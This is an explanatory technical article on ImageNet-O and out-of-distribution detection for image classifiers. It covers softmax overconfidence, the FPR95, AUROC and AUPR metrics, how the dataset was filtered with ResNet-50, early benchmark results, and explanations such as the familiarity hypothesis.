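# Confident predictions on unfamiliar classes: ImageNet-O and out-of-distribution detection

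## Classifiers, unfamiliar classes and how detection is measured

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. The standard list in research is ImageNet-1K, a set of 1,000 classes with about 1.2 million training photographs. A classifier trained on it will give one of those 1,000 labels to any picture, including pictures of things that are not on the list. Out-of-distribution detection is the attempt to identify such pictures before anyone relies on the label. ImageNet-O tests how well that works, using 2,000 natural photographs that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, selected because a classifier was confidently wrong about them.

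Hendrycks and colleagues print a photograph of the photosphere, the visible surface of the sun, for which ImageNet-1K has no class. ResNet-50, a widely used neural network with 50 layers, labelled it a jellyfish with 99% confidence. The same network labelled a picture of verdigris, the green crust that forms on copper, a jigsaw puzzle, also with 99% confidence. Its confidence should have been low for both images.

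### From image to probabilities

ResNet-50 and networks like it work in stages. Most of the layers serve to turn the pixels into a single vector of numbers, the features, written $h$ below. In ResNet-50 this vector has 2,048 entries. The last layer then computes one number per class, the logit, as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

$$z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$$

Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities:

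$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The label is the class with the largest $p_i$, and that largest value is what people usually mean by the classifier's confidence.

If a classifier has three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so softmax gives probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising the top logit from 2 to 5 increases that class's probability to 98%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) give this fast growth of the exponential as a reason softmax so often produces high confidence.

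The probabilities always add up to 1 over the listed classes, so no result of this arithmetic means "none of these". The probabilities also depend only on the differences between logits. If 10 is subtracted from each, so that 5, 1 and 0 become −5, −9 and −10, the top class still gets 98%, because the common factor cancels. A picture that fits every class badly, but one of them less badly than the rest, can therefore get the same probabilities as a typical example of that class. The closest output to "none of these" would be an even spread, 0.1% for each of 1,000 classes, but Hendrycks and Gimpel found that networks rarely produce one for unfamiliar inputs. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%.

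Most detectors leave the trained classifier unchanged and compute a warning signal from its features, logits or probabilities. An alternative is to add a 1,001st class for everything outside the original 1,000. Hendrycks and colleagues note that such a class was fairly common before neural networks, but that a neural network needs examples of unfamiliar inputs to learn it. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, object that there is no end to such examples, which makes retraining on them intractable.

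### What counts as out-of-distribution

An image is in-distribution (ID) if it shows an object from one of the classifier's training classes, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it doesn't. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) applies this strictly, so an OOD image may not contain a known object even in the background. For example, a photograph labelled "sky" is ID if it contains an aeroplane, because ImageNet-1K has a class for aeroplanes. This standard is demanding because the thousand classes cover much of what appears in everyday photographs.

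The word "distribution" suggests something broader than this, which has caused a fair amount of confusion. Statisticians describe a dataset by the joint distribution of its inputs $X$ (here, images) and labels $Y$, and either can change between training and use. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the term semantic shift for a change in which classes appear, and covariate shift for a change in how the images look while the classes stay the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as separate axes. In its examples from a deployed system, a bicycle is a semantic shift if the system has no such class, and nightfall is a covariate shift because familiar objects appear in worse light.

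OOD detection for image classifiers is mostly about semantic shift, where images come from new classes. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) count a blurry photograph of a dog as ID, and a good classifier should still call it a dog. Yang and colleagues allow some exceptions. For instance, a classifier of medical scans might reasonably reject anything that differs from its training data in any respect. Such exceptions hardly arise for ImageNet, but changes in class and appearance are hard to separate in practice because new classes also bring new-looking images. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to separate them in ImageNet-O by drawing the photographs from ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes, contains ImageNet-1K and was collected through the same process.

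OOD images also differ in how far they lie from the known classes. ImageNet-1K has a class for triceratops but none for *Tyrannosaurus rex*. A picture of a T. rex is near-OOD because it closely resembles a known class. Close-ups of textures and computer-generated blobs, which earlier tests relied on, are far-OOD.

Researchers can separate near and far datasets by meaning when there are only a few classes. For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues count other pictures of objects as near, and house numbers, textures and scenery as far. They found no such clear line for the 1,000 varied classes of ImageNet-1K, so they ran the detectors first and put the datasets that proved hard in the near group. This is a sensible way to organise a benchmark, but it makes the finding "detectors do worse on near-OOD images" partly true by construction for ImageNet-1K,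 where only the size of the gap is informative.

### Two neighbouring problems

Bitterwolf and colleagues describe open-set recognition as OOD detection with the added requirement that the system label known classes accurately. However, Yang and colleagues hold that OOD detection must not reduce accuracy on known classes either, and they see the difference between the fields mostly in research habits. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset into known and unknown classes and discourage extra training data, whereas OOD researchers treat a whole dataset as known and use other datasets for the unknown classes. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, observe that people often use the two names interchangeably. The detection measures described below ignore labels, so a dog that passes the detector counts as a success even if the classifier then calls it a cat.

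Calibration is different from the ability to detect OOD images. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so it correctly classifies 60% of the pictures to which it gives 60% confidence. Yang and colleagues point out that calibration concerns only ID data. A classifier could be perfectly calibrated on all 1,000 known classes and still label a picture of the sun's photosphere a jellyfish with 99% confidence, because no such picture was used to measure calibration. A poorly calibrated classifier can also detect OOD images well, because detection only requires ID images to get higher confidence than OOD images. If every ID image got a confidence between 30% and 40%, and every OOD image one between 10% and 20%, the confidences might be poor estimates of accuracy but would still separate the two groups perfectly.

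### Scores and thresholds

A detector boils each image down to one number, the detection score $S(x)$, which should be higher when the image looks in-distribution. It then compares that number with a threshold $\lambda$:

$$x \text{ is } \begin{cases} \text{accepted as ID} & \text{if } S(x) \ge \lambda \\ \text{rejected as OOD} & \text{if } S(x) < \lambda \end{cases}$$

An accepted image keeps the classifier's label. If an image is rejected, the system might ask a person, move to a safe state or give no answer, depending on the application. Scores that need no retraining are called post-hoc scores.

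The simplest detection score is the classifier's confidence, measured as its maximum softmax probability (MSP). Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP after finding that OOD images tend to get lower values than correctly classified ID images, even when the values are misleading as probabilities. It has been the standard baseline ever since, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes it as nontrivial to surpass.

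Researchers commonly set the threshold so that 95% of ID images pass. This requires no guess about which unfamiliar things will turn up, but it rejects 2,250 images of known objects from the 45,000 ID test images that Zhang and colleagues use for ImageNet-1K. For a ResNet-50 scored by MSP, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the 95% threshold fell at a confidence of 38%, so a photosphere classified with 99% confidence would pass as ID.

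### FPR95, AUROC and AUPR

Plain accuracy is a poor way to grade a detector. The usual test with ImageNet-O sets its 2,000 photographs against 10,000 ID images, so a detector that accepted everything would be right 83% of the time and would have detected nothing. Three other measures have become standard, and a small invented example is enough to show how each works. Take 20 ID images (I) and 10 OOD images (O), and line them up from the highest detection score to the lowest:

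`IIIIIIIII O II O III O II O III | OO I OOOO`

The bar marks the threshold. Of the 20 ID images, 19 (95%) lie to its left and pass. Of the 10 OOD images, 4 also pass. FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted at this threshold, which here is 40%. Lower is better, and an uninformative score would give 95%, because OOD images would pass as often as ID ones.

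AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures detection without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves across the full range of scores. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image. The example has 20 × 10 = 200 such pairs, and the ID image scores higher in 168 of them, so the AUROC is 84%. Chance performance is 50%, and perfect performance is 100%.

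AUROC can fall while FPR95 stays the same. If the four accepted OOD images moved to the front of the line, ahead of every ID image, FPR95 would stay at 40% because the same four images would pass, but AUROC would drop to 59%. A detector that makes a few wildly overconfident mistakes can therefore look tolerable on FPR95 and close to useless on AUROC.

AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve, and it depends on which class the researcher calls positive. With OOD as positive, recall is the share of OOD images that the detector rejects, and precision is the share of rejected images that are OOD. At the bar above, recall is 6 out of 10 and precision is 6 out of 7. Averaging precision over all levels of recall gives an AUPR of about 79%. With ID as positive, the same line of images gives about 92%.

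The chance level for AUPR also depends on which class is called positive, because it equals that class's share of the test set. In this example it is 33% for OOD and 67% for ID. Hendrycks and Gimpel saw the same effect in real data when they tested a CIFAR-10 classifier against photographs of scenes. The AUROC was 95% whichever class they called positive, but the AUPR was 89% with ID as positive (chance 33%) and 97% with OOD as positive (chance 67%).

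An AUPR score therefore means little unless the reader knows the ratio of OOD to ID images in the test. If the example had 200 ID images instead of 20, spread along the line in the same proportions, FPR95 and AUROC would not change. But the detector would reject 10 ID images along with the 6 OOD ones, and precision at that threshold would fall from 86% to 38%. Some researchers consider this sensitivity useful, because unfamiliar things are often rare in practice and false alarms then far outnumber correct ones. For ImageNet-O, Hendrycks and colleagues report AUPR with OOD as the positive class. The test has 2,000 OOD images out of 12,000, so chance is 16.67%, and even a score of 20% is slightly better than guessing.

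Papers also define FPR95 differently. The definition above treats ID as the positive class, as Liang and colleagues did in 2017 and Rozumnyi and colleagues did in 2026. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich instead treat OOD as positive. They set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of OOD images, and measure the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD. Recent papers still differ. *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on detection in graph data, also counts misclassified ID samples, while *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, calls OOD the positive class but sets the threshold so that 95% of ID data pass.

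This choice changes the result. To catch at least 95% of the ten OOD images in the example, the detector has to catch all ten. The bar must therefore move left past the first O, and the detector then wrongly flags 11 of the 20 ID images as OOD.

| Measure | Positive class | Value in the example | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95, as Liang and colleagues define it | ID | 40% | 95% |
| FPR95, reversed | OOD | 55% | 95% |
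| AUROC | either | 84% | 50% |
| AUPR | OOD | 79% | 33% |
| AUPR | ID | 92% | 67% |

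## How ImageNet-O was built and what it first showed

Before ImageNet-O, researchers usually trained a classifier on one dataset and tested it on unfamiliar images from another. For ImageNet classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues list test images such as random noise, computer-generated blobs, close-ups from the Describable Textures Dataset, and photographs of places from Places365. They object that many of these images differ from ImageNet photographs in far more than their subject. A detector could flag some of them from local pixel statistics alone.

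Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, showed that a detector could do well on most of the standard tests of the time without any information about shapes or objects. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, they built a deliberately crude detector that fitted a mixture of three bell curves to the pixel values in each colour channel, then checked how well a new image's pixels matched. Its average precision, a common estimate of AUPR, was between 97% and almost 100% on four of five tests. It scored only 58% on the fifth, where most of the unfamiliar images were patches of scenery with uniform colour and texture, but measuring the strength of the edges in each image gave about 87.5% on that test.

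Ahmed and Courville then left one CIFAR-10 class at a time out of training and tested whether the crude detector could identify images of that class as new. Its average precision over the ten classes was 11%, compared with about 10% for guessing. All the images came from the same dataset, so the detector could no longer rely on differences between sources.

They concluded that a detector should respond to a change in the object and ignore changes in things like cameras and image compression. They recommended taking the known and unknown classes from the same collection, and proposed harder tests with closely related ImageNet classes. In one, a classifier is trained on eleven breeds of hound and must flag the twelfth as unfamiliar. MSP had an average precision of 24% on this test, compared with about 8% for chance.

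Hendrycks and colleagues cite this critique, and ImageNet-O follows the same principle on a larger scale. But Ahmed and Courville also warned against relying on a single fixed set of unknown classes, and ImageNet-O tests every detector on the same 2,000 photographs. A fixed set may happen to reward detectors that respond to photographers' habits, such as tending to show ringneck snakes in human hands and race cars on race tracks. ImageNet-O covers many classes, which dilutes the effect of any one such habit.

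Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted the images to be hard. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model fail, typically by slightly altering a photograph's pixels. They argue that an attacker who can submit any image doesn't need to alter pixels, because ordinary photographs that fool the classifier already exist. They call such photographs natural adversarial examples, and they collected them to measure worst-case performance. Results on ImageNet-O therefore don't estimate how often a classifier fails on unfamiliar images in general.

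### Choosing the photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues first chose 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes to count as known. They describe these classes as covering most of the broad categories in ImageNet-1K. The full list, in Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues' *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials*, leans heavily towards household objects, tools and food. Only 16 of the 200 classes are animals, and none is a dog, although ImageNet-1K has separate classes for Norwich and Norfolk terriers. The list includes jellyfish and jigsaw puzzle, the labels that ResNet-50 gave to the photosphere and the verdigris.

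The unfamiliar photographs came from ImageNet-21K, which was collected through the same process as ImageNet-1K. All 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes were removed first, including the 800 not chosen as known.

They then ran a ResNet-50 on the remaining photographs and kept those it assigned to an ImageNet-1K class with high confidence. Since their detection score was MSP, a ResNet-50 detector would be most likely to misclassify these photographs as in-distribution. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (Basart, 2021), a doctoral thesis by one of the dataset's creators, explains that they picked ResNet-50 because so many people use it.

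Researchers had already applied this technique, called adversarial filtration, to language datasets. It is useful because it removes examples that a model can solve with a simple shortcut, such as recognising a cow by the green pasture behind it. Basart notes that language researchers generally use filtration to discard the easiest examples, whereas the ImageNet-O team used it to keep only the hardest.

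The last step was to select 2,000 photographs by hand. According to Basart, each photograph had to show a single, recognisable instance of its class. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so graduate students memorised the class lists to spot such photographs. Labelling ImageNet-O and a companion dataset took several months. ImageNet-O has ten photographs for each known class, the same ratio as in ImageNetV2, a re-collected version of the ImageNet test set.

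Checking by hand was especially important because the filter was more likely to pass mislabelled photographs. If someone had filed a photograph of a jellyfish under a class outside ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 would have labelled it a jellyfish with high confidence, and the photograph would have passed the filter even though the classifier was right. Such mistakes could therefore be much more common among the candidates than in ImageNet-21K as a whole. The check missed some of them, and Bitterwolf and colleagues later found objects from ImageNet-1K classes in ImageNet-O.

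The creators advise training only on ImageNet-1K, because the test becomes trivial for a model that has trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the photographs. Basart suggests using the 800 unused classes as example outliers for methods that train on outliers. The team did not test classifiers with an extra "background" class, since ImageNet has none, and Basart concedes that such a classifier might assign the ImageNet-O photographs to that class.

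### The chance level

To run the test, a researcher takes a classifier that can name the 200 known classes and computes its confidence on the ImageNet-O photographs and on the ImageNet-1K validation images for those classes. There are 50 validation images per class, or 10,000 in total.

The chance AUPR of 16.67% follows from these counts. If the scores were random, about one in six rejected images would be OOD at any threshold, so precision would be about one sixth at every level of recall.

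A detector can do worse than this, but it cannot reach zero. Suppose that every OOD image got higher confidence than every ID image. The detector would then reject all 10,000 ID images before it reached the first OOD one, and precision at the $k$-th OOD image would be $k/(10{,}000 + k)$. Averaging this over all 2,000 OOD images gives the lowest possible score:

$$\frac{1}{2{,}000}\sum_{k=1}^{2{,}000} \frac{k}{10{,}000 + k} \approx 8.8\%$$

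AUPR therefore ranges from 8.8% to 100%, with chance near the bottom. Using all 1,000 known classes instead of 200 would give 50,000 ID images and lower the chance level to 3.8%, so AUPR figures from the two set-ups are not comparable.

### The first results

Hendrycks and colleagues published scores for 25 network designs alongside the 2021 conference version of their paper. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, slightly below chance, which suggests that its confidence was if anything a little higher on the unfamiliar photographs than on the familiar ones. Seven other designs also scored below chance. These are some of the results, all with MSP as the detection score:

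| Network | AUPR on ImageNet-O |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15.2% |
| AlexNet | 15.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 16.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 16.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.2% |
| *Chance* | *16.7%* |
| ResNet-101 | 17.2% |
| DeiT-tiny | 17.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 18.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 20.5% |
| Res2Net-152 | 23.9% |
| DeiT-base | 24.8% |

Larger networks did better within each family. Among the ResNets, the score rose from 15.2% for ResNet-18, which has 18 layers, to 18.0% for ResNet-152, which has 152. Changes in design could matter more than size. Res2Net-152, which keeps ResNet-152's overall plan but uses a newer type of building block, scored 23.9%. Other changes did little. Adding Squeeze-and-Excitation, a module that reweights a network's internal channels, raised ResNet-152's score only to 18.7%.

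DeiT-base, a transformer, had the highest score at 24.8%, only about a tenth of the way from chance to a perfect score. Stronger classifiers have appeared since.

Training on more kinds of photographs did not by itself improve detection. Basart trained a ResNet-50 on the scenes in Places365 before training it on ImageNet-1K. Its AUPR was 14.88%, compared with 16.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Basart reports that popular data augmentation methods, which alter training images to make a network more robust, hardly improved detection either.

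MSP might have caused the low scores, so Hendrycks and colleagues tried three alternatives. One, MaxLogit, uses the largest logit instead of the largest probability. It lowered DenseNet-121's score from 16.1% to 15.8% and raised a ResNeXt-101's from 20.5% to 20.6%. Across more than ten models, it was slightly worse than MSP. They also trained a ResNet with an extra branch that learns to estimate the network's confidence. This scored 14.3%, about two points below MSP.

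The third alternative was to train the network on an additional task, predicting how far an image has been rotated. The idea is that a network has to learn something about the shape of objects to tell which way up they go. ResNet-50 scored 16.2% both with and without this task. A similar task helped slightly in Ahmed and Courville's tests on related ImageNet classes, raising average precision with MSP by between 0.1 and 1.7 points, depending on the group of classes.

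Hendrycks and colleagues left out two well-known methods, so the first results covered only a narrow range of detectors. ODIN, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires tuning on OOD data, a practice that other researchers had criticised. Outlier Exposure trains a classifier on examples of unfamiliar images, but Hendrycks and the others who proposed it had not managed to make it work on ImageNet-1K at the usual 224 × 224 pixels.

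### What the filter builds in

ResNet-50's score is the least informative of these results because the team chose photographs that had fooled a ResNet-50. Suppose, for example, that a classifier is overconfident on 500 of 10,000 unfamiliar photographs, and a researcher keeps only those 500. The classifier's failure rate rises from 5% on the original photographs to 100% on the new set.

Suppose that classifier B was also overconfident on 500 of the original 10,000 photographs. If its errors were unrelated to A's, B would fail on only about 25 of the 500 photographs in the filtered set. If both had the same weaknesses, it would fail on nearly all of them. Unlike A's result, B's therefore shows how far the two classifiers share their mistakes.

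Basart calls this transfer, and counts it as successful if unseen models do not perform significantly better on average than the model used for filtering. The results in the published table largely meet this standard. The 24 designs other than ResNet-50 have a mean AUPR of 18.5%, about two points higher than ResNet-50's, and five of them score lower than ResNet-50. The clearest exceptions are Res2Net-152 and DeiT-base, which score about eight points higher than ResNet-50.

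However, a low score doesn't always mean that a network shares ResNet-50's weaknesses. A poor classifier that was overconfident on 6,000 of the original 10,000 photographs would fail on about 300 of the filtered 500 even if its errors were unrelated to ResNet-50's. This might explain the results for AlexNet and the smallest ResNets. DenseNet-121 is better evidence for transfer because it scored 16.1% even though its accuracy on ImageNet-1K is similar to ResNet-50's and its layers are connected differently. Measuring the filter's effect exactly would require a second set of photographs from the same classes that hadn't been filtered with ResNet-50.

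Even the ResNet-50 in the table may not be the network that did the filtering. Basart mentions training a new ResNet-50 from scratch as a baseline, and its accuracy on ImageNet-A, the companion set of hard photographs of known classes, matches the figure in the table. If the table reports this new network, its 16.2% also partly reflects transfer, although between very similar networks.

*A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) criticises the filter more strongly. It calls ImageNet-O "strongly biased" because ResNet-50's softmax confidence alone decided which photographs counted as hard. In the paper's own tests, ResNet-50 did worse than every other model, and many models did quite well. The paper concludes that results on ImageNet-O don't reflect a model's true ability to detect unfamiliar classes, and proposes generating a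 separate test for each classifier, with several levels of difficulty.

This conflicts with the original table, where five designs scored below ResNet-50. The two studies tested different collections of models, which may be enough to explain the conflict. Alternatively, the later study may have used a ResNet-50 with the same weights as the filter, whereas the original table used a newly trained one. In that case, the filter would penalise one particular trained network much more than the ResNet-50 design in general.

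Evidence from language models makes this explanation plausible. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues filtered four language datasets with each of 18 models in turn, then tested all 18 on what remained. Filtering with a strong model made the data harder for nearly all the models. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

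But the filter affected some models more than others. When a tested model started from the same pretrained network as the filter model, it usually fell several places in the ranking, and it never rose. The choice of filter also changed the order of the other models. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filter model itself to measure how hard the data are.

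These findings apply only partly to ImageNet-O. The language models whose performance fell most shared pretrained weights with the filter, while a ResNet-50 trained from scratch shares only its design and training data. The filtering procedures also differ, since Phang and colleagues removed easy examples over repeated rounds. Their finding that filtered data are harder for other models too supports Hendrycks and colleagues' claim of transfer, but the comparison with ResNet-50 becomes unreliable.

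ImageNet-A provides closer evidence, because its creators also filtered it with ResNet-50. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against ordinary ImageNet accuracy and found a sharp bend at ResNet-50, which they attribute to the filter. Accuracy on ImageNet-A stayed near chance for networks less accurate than ResNet-50 and rose steeply for more accurate ones. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) nevertheless found that EfficientNets, a different family of networks, also struggled on ImageNet-A.

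A bend of this kind would make newer networks' improvement over ResNet-50 look larger than it is. The ResNets show no obvious bend on ImageNet-O. Those with 18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers score 15.2%, 16.0%, 16.2%, 17.2% and 18.0%. But these scores are all within three points of one another and close to chance, so a modest effect would be hard to see.

The filter also affects comparisons between detection scores, because it kept photographs on which MSP fails, whether or not another score would have detected them. A score that draws on different information therefore has an advantage over MSP on ImageNet-O, even if the two would do equally well on unfiltered photographs. This advantage depends on how closely the scores agree, and it is probably small for MaxLogit, which comes from the same final layer as MSP. The learned confidence branch had more room to benefit but still did worse than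 MSP, and the filter is a less likely explanation for that failure than it would have been for a success.

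## Why classifiers are confident about classes they never saw

A classifier is confident about an unfamiliar photograph when one logit is well above all the others. With ordinary photographs like those in ImageNet-O, this most likely happens because the features a network learns from known objects also respond to unfamiliar ones. Softmax allows high confidence on any input, and a mathematical property of common networks guarantees it for some extreme inputs, but neither fact explains why it happens with ordinary photographs.

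### Softmax compares only the known classes

Logits of 6, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 99%, whether or not the picture shows any of the three classes. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) puts this formally. A classifier models $p(y \mid x, y \in \mathcal{F})$, the probability of label $y$ for image $x$ given that the object belongs to the set $\mathcal{F}$ of familiar classes. The probability that the picture really shows a familiar class $k$ has a second factor:

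$$p(y = k \mid x) = p(y = k \mid x, y \in \mathcal{F}) \times p(y \in \mathcal{F} \mid x)$$

The classifier estimates only the first factor. The second equals 1 for every training image, so training can't show when it is lower. If there were a 2% chance that the picture of the photosphere showed any ImageNet-1K object, 99% confidence in "jellyfish" would mean about a 2% chance that it showed a jellyfish.

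*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) describes deep networks as designed for a closed set of classes. It reports that rejecting images with a low softmax probability helped somewhat, but did not solve the problem of "fooling images", unrecognisable pictures that networks label with high confidence.

The missing factor affects both near-OOD and far-OOD images, but it only makes high confidence possible. Three equal logits would give each class a probability of 33%, so something else must raise one logit far above the rest to produce high confidence.

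### Inputs far from the training data

For extreme inputs, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this always happens in a large family of networks. Many image classifiers, including ResNet-50, use an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within region $l$, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

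$$f(x) = V^l x + a^l$$

Here $V^l$ has one row per class. The theorem assumes that no region's $V^l$ contains two identical rows, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. Then for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ such that

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \frac{\exp(f_k(\alpha x))}{\sum_r \exp(f_r(\alpha x))} = 1$$

Multiplying every pixel value by $\alpha$ moves the input outwards along a straight ray. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it, so a ray that leaves a region can never return. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $r$ is

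$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_r(\alpha x) = \alpha (v_k - v_r) \cdot x + (a_k - a_r)$$

where $v_k$ and $v_r$ are rows of that region's matrix. For the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$, this gap grows in proportion to $\alpha$. If there are three classes and the top logit leads both others by exactly $\alpha$, the confidence is 58% at $\alpha = 1$, 98.7% at $\alpha = 5$ and 99.99% at $\alpha = 10$.

Softmax alone does not produce this result. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of functions that peak at the training examples and fade with distance. Far from the training data, all the logits approach zero, so the class probabilities become nearly equal.

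Hein and colleagues then tested the theorem by scaling up random noise until a network gave it 99.9% confidence. This always worked, with a median scaling factor of 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled inputs were not valid images, because pixel values have to lie between 0 and 1. The theorem requires an unlimited range, and they state that it does not directly apply to images. When they moved the scaled noise back into the valid range, ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of it.

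ImageNet-O photographs come from the same collection as the training images and are neither noise nor scaled-up inputs. The theorem also doesn't cover transformers such as DeiT, whose attention layers are not piecewise linear, yet ImageNet-O is hard for them too.

Another experiment by Hein and colleagues suggests that overconfidence far from the training data and overconfidence on similar classes are largely separate problems. They trained a CIFAR-10 network to assign equal probability to every class when shown noise, including noise altered to raise the network's confidence. Average confidence on ordinary noise fell from 83% to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes. On house numbers it fell from 80% to 26%. But on CIFAR-100, which contains pictures of other objects in the same style, it was 76% with or without this training.

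### Features that known and unknown objects share

A classifier in training learns features that help separate the known classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that separates cars from trucks. Because the obvious differences between dogs and vehicles never mattered in training, the classifier may confidently label a dog a truck if the dog happens to share the features that distinguish trucks from cars.

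Li and colleagues trained a small ResNet on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The features of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, because training had never required the network to tell them apart. A score based on distance from the known classes in feature space had an AUROC of only 54%.

Even if the features capture what is new about an object, the last layer may discard it. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but the differences between its 1,000 logits depend on at most 999 directions in feature space. The features can therefore change in at least 1,049 independent directions without altering the probabilities.

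This cause does apply to natural near-OOD photographs. For example, features that separate triceratops from the other 999 classes may not separate it from the similar-looking *Tyrannosaurus rex*.

The resemblance can also be more superficial. While choosing images for ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that classifiers overgeneralised visual concepts, for example by confusing metal with sundials and thin radiating lines with harvestmen, a type of long-legged arachnid. Classifiers also relied heavily on colour and texture. One confidently labelled a picture a banana, but labelled it correctly when the colours were different. Classifiers also associated backgrounds with classes, such as snow with shovels and leafy branches with white-headed capuchin monkeys.

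Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that some of these habits may also explain the errors on ImageNet-O. This is plausible because a classifier that associates snow with shovels could do so whatever else is in the picture. But they based these remarks on looking through tens of thousands of candidate photographs of known classes, and did not measure how often each habit caused an error on ImageNet-O.

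Li and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on close-ups of striped textures. The classifiers were as confident about these as about known objects, and every score based on the logits did about as well as chance at telling the two apart. Texture images are usually far-OOD, so a single familiar property may be enough to make a classifier confident about an image that is otherwise very different from its training data.

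Li and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the problem comes from information missing from the features. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and novel images, although a real detector would have no novel images to train on. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two groups on ImageNet-OOD, a test set of unseen classes. With the largest network, which had trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than five points below perfect. A nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, so Li and colleagues overstate the result when they call this error irreducible for any method that uses the features.

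A larger part of the problem is that no one can tell in advance which features a detector will need. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful combinations of features for a given novel dataset, the distance score improved by more than ten points on average. But for one transformer, the selection that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and photographs of plants and animals.

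Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap by recording how a network's internal representation changes when parts of the network are switched off. In 19 test settings, a linear classifier trained with examples of the novel class had an AUROC between 87% and 100%, and no detector fitted only to known classes matched it. For example, when the novel class was messages from a discussion group about Mac hardware, the classifier reached 88%, while the detectors scored between 51% and 60%.

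### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis offers a possible explanation for why confidence can detect unfamiliar objects even if networks lack features for novelty. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) summarises it as the claim that deep networks detect the absence of familiarity instead of the presence of novelty.

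A logit is a weighted sum of feature responses, and each feature responds to some pattern in the image. The argument is that a novel object usually contains fewer of the patterns that count towards any known class, so its largest logit is lower. This doesn't require the classifier to recognise what is new about the object.

Dietterich and Guyer counted active features in a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Pictures of those six classes activated about ten features above 1, while pictures of the other four activated about six.

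They then examined which features caused the drop. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including boats and dogs, and tested it on seven others, including cats and buses. To find features that responded to the object and not just its background, they blurred the object and recorded which activations changed.

Across 857 pictures of novel objects, almost all the variation in the largest logit, used here as the score, came from features that respond to an object and count in favour of the predicted class. In the picture with the lowest score, weak responses from these features reduced the logit by 6.2, compared with 1.3 for the other object-sensitive features combined. Some novel objects had the highest scores because they activated these features more strongly than known objects did on average. ImageNet-O's filter probably selected many pictures of this kind, although it used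 softmax confidence instead of the largest logit.

The largest logit and softmax confidence can change by different amounts. If an unfamiliar object lowered every logit by the same amount, the largest logit would fall but softmax confidence would not change. If the object halved logits of 6, 1 and 0, confidence would fall only from 99% to 88%.

If the hypothesis is right, hiding part of a known object should make it look novel, and blurring the known objects did reduce AUROC from 67% to 54%. Training on more classes should also produce more informative features. When Dietterich and Guyer trained a network with ten known classes on 80 additional classes, AUROC rose from 76% to 89%. This result is weaker evidence for the hypothesis, because the network may instead have learned features that respond to novelty. Dietterich and Guyer also predict that a detector will miss a novel object if a familiar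 one appears in the same picture.

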